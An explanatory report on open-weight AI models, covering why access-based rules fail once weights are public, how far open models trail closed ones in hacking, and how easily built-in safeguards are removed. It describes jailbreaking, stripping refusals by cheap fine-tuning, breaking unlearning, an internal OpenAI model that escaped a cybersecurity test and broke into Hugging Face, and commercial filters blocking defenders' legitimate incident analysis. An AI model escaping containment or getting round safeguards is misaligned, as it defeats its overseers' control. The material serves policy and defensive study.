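# Open-weight AI models and the AI rules that fail together once weights are public

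## What open weights are and what access-based rules take for granted

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds to any input, so anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through a service the developer controls. The most capable models have generally been closed, with the best open-weight models some months behind.

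The difference matters for regulation because governments and companies have written many of their AI rules with closed models in mind. These rules require somebody to test a model, turn away certain customers, monitor what users do, or pay for damage. Once the weights are public, no company controls access to the model, so some of these rules stop working and the rest work less well.

### Weights, access and safeguards

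Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Training produces a set of files full of numbers, which cost almost nothing to copy. Running them can be harder. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones are Chinese, including the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

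There are several steps between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. A company can keep a model entirely to itself, offer it through an app, or sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the company's computers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, for example to make it better at legal drafting. The customer gets the adapted model's answers but not its weights. Open weights are the next step, and a few developers also publish the training data and code.

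People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of these releases leave out the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it. Many come with a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025) doubt that such terms restrain anyone determined to ignore them, and cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

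Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use, and with open weights it matters where they sit. Some are inside the weights, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Others surround the model, such as input and output filters, account monitoring and bans. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that anyone holding the weights can trivially disable the surrounding safeguards, though these still help against accidents and unsophisticated users.

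### The same request on two routes

Someone who wants a program that will break into a hospital's network and lock its files could ask a closed model through its API or an open-weight model running on their own machine. The parties who could see or stop the request differ as follows.

| Party | Request to a hosted closed model | Request to a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Can read the request and the answer, block either, and close the account | Sees nothing; only refusals trained into the weights still act |
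| The site that distributes the weights | Has no role | May record the download; can delete its own copy of the files |
| A company renting out the computer | Is the developer or its contractor | Knows who is paying; drops out if the user owns the machine |
| The hospital | Can detect and repel the attack | Can detect and repel the attack |
| The police | Can seek account records from the developer | Must start from the traces of the attack |

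Attackers write prompts that get past a hosted model's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says their success rate is still high. But the developer can learn from a successful jailbreak and fix the weakness for every user at once.

Once someone has downloaded a model, its trained refusals are the last obstacle to misuse, and often a weak one. When the UK AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. If a model refuses more firmly, a user can change its weights or use a version someone else has changed. Thousands of open-weight text models now in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues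 (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how to remove refusals, because one skilled team can do it and republish the result for everyone.

Many people use open-weight models through commercial hosts instead of downloading them, and these hosts can filter and log requests much as a closed developer does. For example, Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. But a host's control lasts only while the user stays, because a banned customer can switch to another host or download the weights.

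An incident in July 2026 allowed a rough comparison of hosted and open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked it because it was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial providers' filters had blocked defenders because they could not distinguish them from attackers. A downloaded model has no such filter, which avoids this mistake but also leaves attackers' requests unfiltered. Hugging Face declined to treat the episode as an argument against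 safeguards on hosted models.

A developer can also undo the release of a closed model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, existing copies would still work.

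### Five instruments and the premise they share

Current AI governance relies mostly on five kinds of rule. In pre-release testing, the developer or an outside evaluator checks a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the results inform the decision to release it. Usage policies list forbidden uses, and providers enforce them by suspending offenders. Monitoring requires the provider to examine requests and answers for signs of abuse. Customer checks, also called know-your-customer rules, require a provider to establish who its customers are before serving them. Developer liability makes a developer legally responsible for harm its model helps to cause, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm.

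All five assume, to different degrees, that someone controls access to the model. Usage policies, monitoring and customer checks plainly depend on it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier framework, written for advanced models in general, to models with public weights. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on customer checks, limits on what passes through the API, and oversight of how and where people deploy the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues concluded that all three "depend on the developer retaining control of the interface". Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the new framework jointly with Z.AI, which publishes open weights itself, so this conclusion does not come from opponents of openness.

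Testing also depends on access control, though less directly. An evaluator who tests a hosted service with its filters on sees the behavior that users will get. Anyone can modify published weights, so the evaluator has to consider what a skilled outsider could make of them, which is harder to determine and usually more worrying. DeepSeek adopted a version of this reasoning in December 2026. It now assesses its hosted service and its downloadable models separately, and tests the downloadable ones without the service's safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

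Of the five instruments, liability depends least on control over access, because a court can still find the company that published the weights. But Tse and colleagues treat it as unsettled who is responsible if a stranger altered the model before the harm occurred. Liability is also a weaker incentive after publication, since a closed developer facing a lawsuit can tighten its safeguards the same day, while one that has published its weights can take few further precautions. Because all five instruments depend to some degree on control over access, publishing the weights can weaken them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

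### Where a control can act

A rule meant to limit harmful uses of AI can apply at four stages: training, publication, access and the harmful act itself.

During training, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the data so that the model never learns it. This is the only kind of safeguard that still works well once the weights are public, because users cannot restore an ability the model never had. However, a model that was taught nothing about a subject may still use documents about it that a user provides.

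A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. The release can still be gradual. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then more widely and through an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer can also lose the choice if someone steals the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but it judged that current security may not hold against sophisticated attackers.

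The third point is access, where usage policies, monitoring and customer checks apply. The fourth is the harmful act, where the controls belong to people who may have nothing to do with AI, such as the hospital's security staff or a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA before making them. These controls work the same way whether the attacker used a hosted model, a downloaded one or no model at all.

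Publishing weights removes most of what rules can do at the third point. It also makes the developer's decisions at the first two, training and release, final. Society then has to rely more on the fourth, and whether that is enough depends partly on how long defenders have had to prepare.

### Misuse by outsiders and harm from a developer's own systems

Discussions of AI risk often conflate two dangers that call for different rules. The first is misuse, where a criminal, a hostile state or a reckless amateur uses a model to do damage. The second is that a developer's own most advanced systems, including ones nobody outside the company can use, cause harm by acting in ways the developer did not intend or could not stop.

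The Hugging Face break-in belongs to the second kind, though this was not clear at first. An experimental OpenAI model had escaped from a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes the intrusion mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". No customer had asked for it, so customer checks and usage policies would not have stopped it. Preventing such events takes better containment of tests, closer supervision inside the laboratory and prompt reporting of incidents. Governments can require companies to do all of this however many open-weight models are in circulation.

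Public weights therefore mainly affect the rules against misuse. Tse and colleagues draw a similar line. They leave loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems escape human direction, off their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. DeepSeek is more cautious and includes loss of control among the four risk areas in which it tests models before publishing them. There is some reason for this caution, because developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including any ability to evade monitoring, and no one can push a correction to all of them. Separating misuse from loss of control still works well enough for sorting rules, although a badly behaved model can be published too.

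### What open weights are good for

Most of the benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control that worries regulators. The most immediate benefit is privacy. A hospital or law firm can run a downloaded model on its own premises, even without an internet connection, and send no data to anyone. For Hugging Face, this meant that the stolen credentials in its attack log never left its systems. The provider also cannot change a downloaded model, raise its price or withdraw it. Businesses want that permanence in something they build on, although it also means that a dangerous model cannot be recalled.

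Open-weight models also tend to be cheap. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 to run on either of two closed Claude models from Anthropic, compared with an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted use, so they reflect pricing strategy as well as openness. There is little evidence on the wider economic gain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models themselves, so they argued by analogy, for instance from an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run.

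Open weights give researchers access to a model's internals, which an API seldom does. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, generally requires the weights, and some of the institute's own safety research depends on them. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims without its permission. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers working on cyber defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Those academics may have only open models to work with.

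Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to leaving the strongest AI systems in the hands of a few companies. He also doubts that American restrictions would keep capable models from malicious users in other countries. Open weights spread the technology, but unevenly. The largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, which Tse and colleagues count as a barrier to misuse, but this also hinders small universities and health services in poor countries. Such users could more realistically benefit from adapting smaller models to neglected languages.

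Tse and colleagues suggest that staged release, or downloads restricted to approved users, could keep many of these benefits with less risk. That seems right for research, and an approved hospital could still keep its data in-house. But someone would have to approve the users, and if that is the developer, Stoica's objection still applies.

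## How long closed models stay ahead of open ones

A rule that controls access to AI models can hold back a dangerous ability only while every model with that ability is closed. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone can download it. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag between two and ten months, and between four and seven months for hacking skills.

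### How an ability reaches public weights

Another developer can train a comparable model. Researchers publish many of their methods, engineers move between companies, and each closed release shows competitors what is achievable. But training from scratch is expensive and takes months.

Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up with a stronger model. A developer sends that model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A competitor can also do it to a closed model whose weights are secret, because it needs only the answers, which any paying customer receives.

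Anthropic and the White House have both accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, but how much distillation helps is disputed. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 that described distilled models as comparable to the originals on selected tests but lacking their full performance. Lebovic thinks this was true until a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

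A developer can also train an existing model further. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. noze's briefing *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites Z.AI's statement that the two models share one base and that the whole improvement came from post-training, the work a developer does after a model has learned from its initial mass of text. This took about two months and made the model much better at hacking. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another organisation with enough computing power and skill could have attempted the same upgrade without asking Z.AI.

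Finally, somebody can steal or leak the weights. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. A public leak of today's best closed model would cut the lag to almost nothing. A thief might instead keep the weights private, which would give one hostile user the model without shortening the lag for everyone else.

### Measuring the lag

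Researchers usually take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored as well, and count the days between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on the index. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model arrives, and then it drops. Two people using the same scores can therefore report different lags, depending on whether they count up to the open model's release or up to the present.

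Combining many tests into one score is hard because not every model has taken the same tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from all the results. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), every 400 points on the scale multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. The research group Epoch AI publishes its own composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points since January 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

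*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from the people who run a coding benchmark called WeirdML, compares models on 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) without combining the scores into a composite. It sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

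All of these methods measure how long ago closed models reached the level open models have reached now. A hospital's security team would rather know when open models will match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

### The UK government's tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It compared the two strongest open-weight candidates then, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models in two ways.

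The first test had 70 tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited a technically minded beginner, 25 someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

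Real attacks require many such skills in sequence, so the institute also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. The institute estimates this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. The institute's headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks.

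The institute compared these results with its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which had trailed by six to ten months. It concluded that the gap had narrowed.

The open models were cheaper on individual tasks as well as on the simulated attack. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The institute used the developers' prices but ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's real bill could differ. Still, DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than forty times cheaper than Opus 4.5, which would let an attacker make many more attempts for the same money.

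The institute admits several limits. Its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean success against a well-guarded company. It gives the network results less weight than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The study covers only hacking, so it does not measure how far open models trail in biology or other fields.

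### Why the answers differ

The main estimates from 2026 are as follows.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
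| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all abilities | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This lag is longer than the British result, but much of the difference comes from the dates used. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 at 157, released in March, and GPT-5.5 at 162, released in April. Counting from those months to October gives six to seven months. Counting to August, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, gives four to five, which is within the institute's range. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some models' scores come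 from only a few tests.

Public benchmarks can make an open model look closer to closed models than private benchmarks do. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so they can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can tune its model to do well on them. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored about 42 on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8. On a widely used public coding benchmark, the scores were closer, at 75 and 87.

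Private benchmarks also have faults, some of which make open models look further behind than they are. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.AI's published results. For general ability, the true lag probably lies between the public and private figures. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag on real work may be longer than either figure, since the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

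Tests also become less useful as models improve. CAISI's mathematics benchmarks could barely separate GLM-5.2 from the best closed models, because nearly all of these models scored above 95%. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore uses a different set of tests for each era of models and scores every model relative to the best of its time.

These differences help explain why researchers disagree even about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The UK institute found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that the general lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Both findings can be right, because Chinese developers have been training their open-weight models specifically for hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

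A lag in months also does not show how large the difference in ability is. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that measured the length of hacking tasks models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. Since 2024 that length has doubled about every 5.7 months, and open models trailed by the same 5.7 months. On that trend, a model L months behind can handle tasks 2^(−L/5.7) times as long as the best closed model can, or about 61% as long at four months and 43% at seven. If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, open models fall further behind in ability, and defenders have more new attacks to prepare for in the same number of months.

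### The lag as preparation time

The UK institute describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards. This period starts when defenders get access and ends when the weights of a comparable open model come out. It can be longer than the measured lag if a developer gives defenders access before the public, and shorter for defenders who get access late.

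In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software flaws by itself, and offered it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, at first for selected security partners, and by 17 September CAISI had published an assessment of it as an open-weight model. On 29 September, after defenders had had about five months with Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open weights, but Epoch's figures also place the two models close together, at 165 and 160.

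Defenders need time to fix flaws as well as find them. Suppose a tester finds a flaw in a hospital's patient-record software in April. The software maker needs two months to confirm it and write a fix, and the hospital installs updates every three months. The hospital is protected by September at the latest, just as the open model is released. If the tester finds the flaw in July, the fix may not be installed until December, when attackers will have had the weights for about three months. Because a fix can take five months to reach the hospital, a five-month head start is only certain to be enough for flaws found on the first day.

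The fixes can themselves help attackers. In open-source software, a fix is often visible in the public code before users receive the update. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks, as it did for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Software makers who used the preparation time to find flaws also have to deliver fixes sooner after writing them.

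Some defenders also get less time to prepare than others. A large bank in a developer's programme for vetted defenders gets months of warning, while a small clinic outside it may not get a comparably strong model until the open weights are released, the same day criminals get them. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, and it may be the first model that can help the clinic.

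An amateur working entirely at home waits longer for open models to catch up with closed ones than a criminal group that can rent or buy a server, because the largest open-weight models need expensive machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year.

The same few months may help much less against other dangers. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but new vaccines and better hospital ventilation take years. The UK study gave no comparable measurement of the lag in dangerous biological skills, so the five-month figure may not apply to them.

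### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Closed developers can protect their lead most directly by making distillation harder. They can limit how many requests a customer sends, look for groups of accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions, ban them, and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training data. Each measure also burdens honest customers, some of whom send millions of requests or want to see the reasoning. These measures protect only closed models, because they depend on the developer controlling access. Once a strong open-weight model exists, anyone can distill from it unobserved. How much these measures would lengthen the lag depends on how much open developers rely on distillation, which outsiders can only guess.

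Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, an advantage that competitors cannot copy from a model's answers. Open developers see less of this feedback because people who download a model send nothing back. The article treats the long-term contest as mainly a question of money, since revenue pays for the next round of training.

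Chip shortages have the same effect. A Chinese developer that cannot buy enough advanced chips, partly because of American export rules, has to split the ones it has between training new models and serving customers. The shortage probably delays new base models more than upgrades to existing ones. GLM-5.3 became the leading open-weight model for hacking without a new base model.

Open developers can lengthen the lag themselves by sharing a model with selected defenders before publishing it, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. This gives defenders time with the same model that attackers will later have, which is more useful than time with a different closed one. Developers could make the delay longer for models with more dangerous abilities.

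The measured lag could also shrink without open models getting any better. Axios reports that some American developers have slowed their releases over security risks. If a company keeps a closed model private for longer, the measured lag is shorter because it is counted from the public release, even though the company's real lead is the same. Raschka similarly points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An unreleased model gives outside defenders no time to prepare unless its developer lets some of them use it.

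## Which safeguards remain in a model that anyone can modify

Once a model with a dangerous ability has public weights, the only protections its developer still provides are those built into the weights. Researchers have cheaply undone most of these. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has lasted longest in tests, but even that seems reversible on small models for less than $100 of computing.

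### Filters, monitoring and bans

A hosted model's filters, activity logs and account bans run on the provider's computers, so none of them comes with the downloaded weights.

Moonshot AI at first offered Kimi K3 only through its own service, behind a filter. On 27 July 2026 it published the weights, a download of about 1.56 terabytes, and Forkast noted that anyone running a private copy avoids the filter. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model both on Moonshot's service with the filter active and on weights that another company hosted without one. The filter may not have been much of an obstacle, since Forkast also describes an evaluation in which K3 helped develop attack code "without pushback".

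Some developers publish companion models that screen requests and answers, and Casper and colleagues list examples from Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA. A school running a homework assistant has good reason to install one, but an attacker does not.

Hidden marks that identify AI-generated text and images have the same weakness. A hosted service can add them to everything it produces, but Tse and colleagues point out that people can run a downloaded model without them, or remove any marking built into the weights.

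### Refusals trained into the weights

A downloaded model still has its refusal training. The developer trains the model on many examples of declining harmful requests until it declines similar ones. This changes how the model responds to questions about nerve agents but leaves most of its knowledge of them in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact.

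Removing a model's refusals is cheap. With $500 of further training, Yong and colleagues cut the share of harmful test requests that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused from 100% to 5%, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* OpenAI researchers did something similar to their company's gpt-oss while deciding whether to release it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals fell to nearly 0% while the model kept its general abilities. Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, concludes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusal behavior "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard".

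*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, describes a pilot test of how models handle terrorist misuse. In the test, open-weight models already modified to stop refusing requests had almost no guardrails left.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters and find that it now refuses less, although nothing in the letters was harmful. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that safeguards block more capabilities in larger models, so losing them matters most in the strongest models.

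### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One approach simulates an attack during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how quickly the dangerous behavior returns, and adjusts the original so that the same attack makes less progress. Another approach, unlearning, tries to erase specific knowledge from a trained model. Circuit breaking, a related method, disrupts the model's internal signals when it starts to process a dangerous subject.

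Researchers usually measure a safeguard's resistance to modification in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of text. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Developers tend to train against a narrow range of attacks, and outsiders try different ones. The methods that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues add that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have broken leading methods with as few as ten training examples on unrelated subjects.

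Enough further training defeats every known safeguard built into a model. A model acquires its abilities through training, and an attacker who has the weights can continue that training for as long as money and data allow. A safeguard can only make this more expensive, at best raising the cost to roughly that of teaching the blocked subject to a model that had never learned it.

Developers could instead publish weights in encrypted form, or tie them to particular chips, so that the model runs only with the developer's approval. Casper and colleagues found that current methods for computing with encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A model restricted in either way would also not be open-weight in the usual sense, because users could not run it independently.

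### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Because knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model, some researchers try to stop the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach with knowledge related to biological weapons.

The researchers used a language model to pick out key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and made a blocklist from them. Software then searched every document in the training data for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need a closer look, and stayed in. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labeled documents to recognize sensitive biology. A list of words cannot distinguish a news story about a flu outbreak from a laboratory study of how flu spreads between mammals,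 so the classifier has to. It scored each document, and the software removed those above a set threshold. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main stage of training they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. For a shorter final stage on more specialized text, they compared using the blocklist alone, which removed 9.4% of documents, with adding the classifier, which cut this to 5%.

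All the models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data for comparison. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless but related to weapons. Many of these questions were easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

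The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not undo filtering. To strengthen the protection, the researchers also taught models false information about biological threats, but this did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

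A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model much. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and nobody had tested whether the same is true of large models.

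### Why filtering did not work for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two scored about the same on biology, whereas gpt-oss should have scored lower if the cuts had worked.

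The two studies are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything on the subject, along with a lot of harmless biology, while OpenAI left about half of several datasets in place. A large model that reads a fact in 50 documents instead of 100 probably still learns it. The OpenAI comparison is also weaker evidence, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models were otherwise nearly identical. Wallace and colleagues inferred from their result that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on the missing biology might not gain much.

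### What later studies found

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) examined how the effects of filtering change as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried both discarding whole documents and blanking out only the medical words and phrases within them. Stray phrases can matter, as when GPT-2, an earlier model, picked up some basic French from quotations scattered through English pages.

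Filtering training data had more effect on larger models. At the largest size, blanking out medical phrases left a model about as good with medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Discarding documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. The phrase-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions at about twice the rate of unfiltered ones, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

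When Rathi and Radford attacked the models, filtering out documents gave much less protection than in *Deep Ignorance*. Undoing it took only 1.5 times as much training text as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing the blanking out of phrases took 13 times as much. The tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering may therefore depend on the subject, the size of the model or the defense they compared it with.

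Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish their weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. But further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

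Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. One attack would take about ten hours on a single rented chip and cost $50. If the cost rose in proportion to a model's size, attacking a model 100 times larger would cost about $5,000, which an organized group could easily afford. The $5,000 figure is only a rough guide, because the amount of training needed may also change with size. That amount grew with size in the protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones.

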